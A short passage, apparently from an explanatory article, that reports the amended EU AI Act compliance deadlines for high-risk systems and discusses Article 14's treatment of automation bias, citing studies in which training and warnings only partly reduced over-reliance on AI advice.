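The EU has given companies more time to comply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reports. The deadline for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

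Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias, but it sets no limit on how often people may follow wrong advice and doesn't specifically require a company to measure this. Awareness may not be enough, since Skitka's training only partly solved the problem and the written warning that Akter and colleagues tested barely reduced the model's influence.
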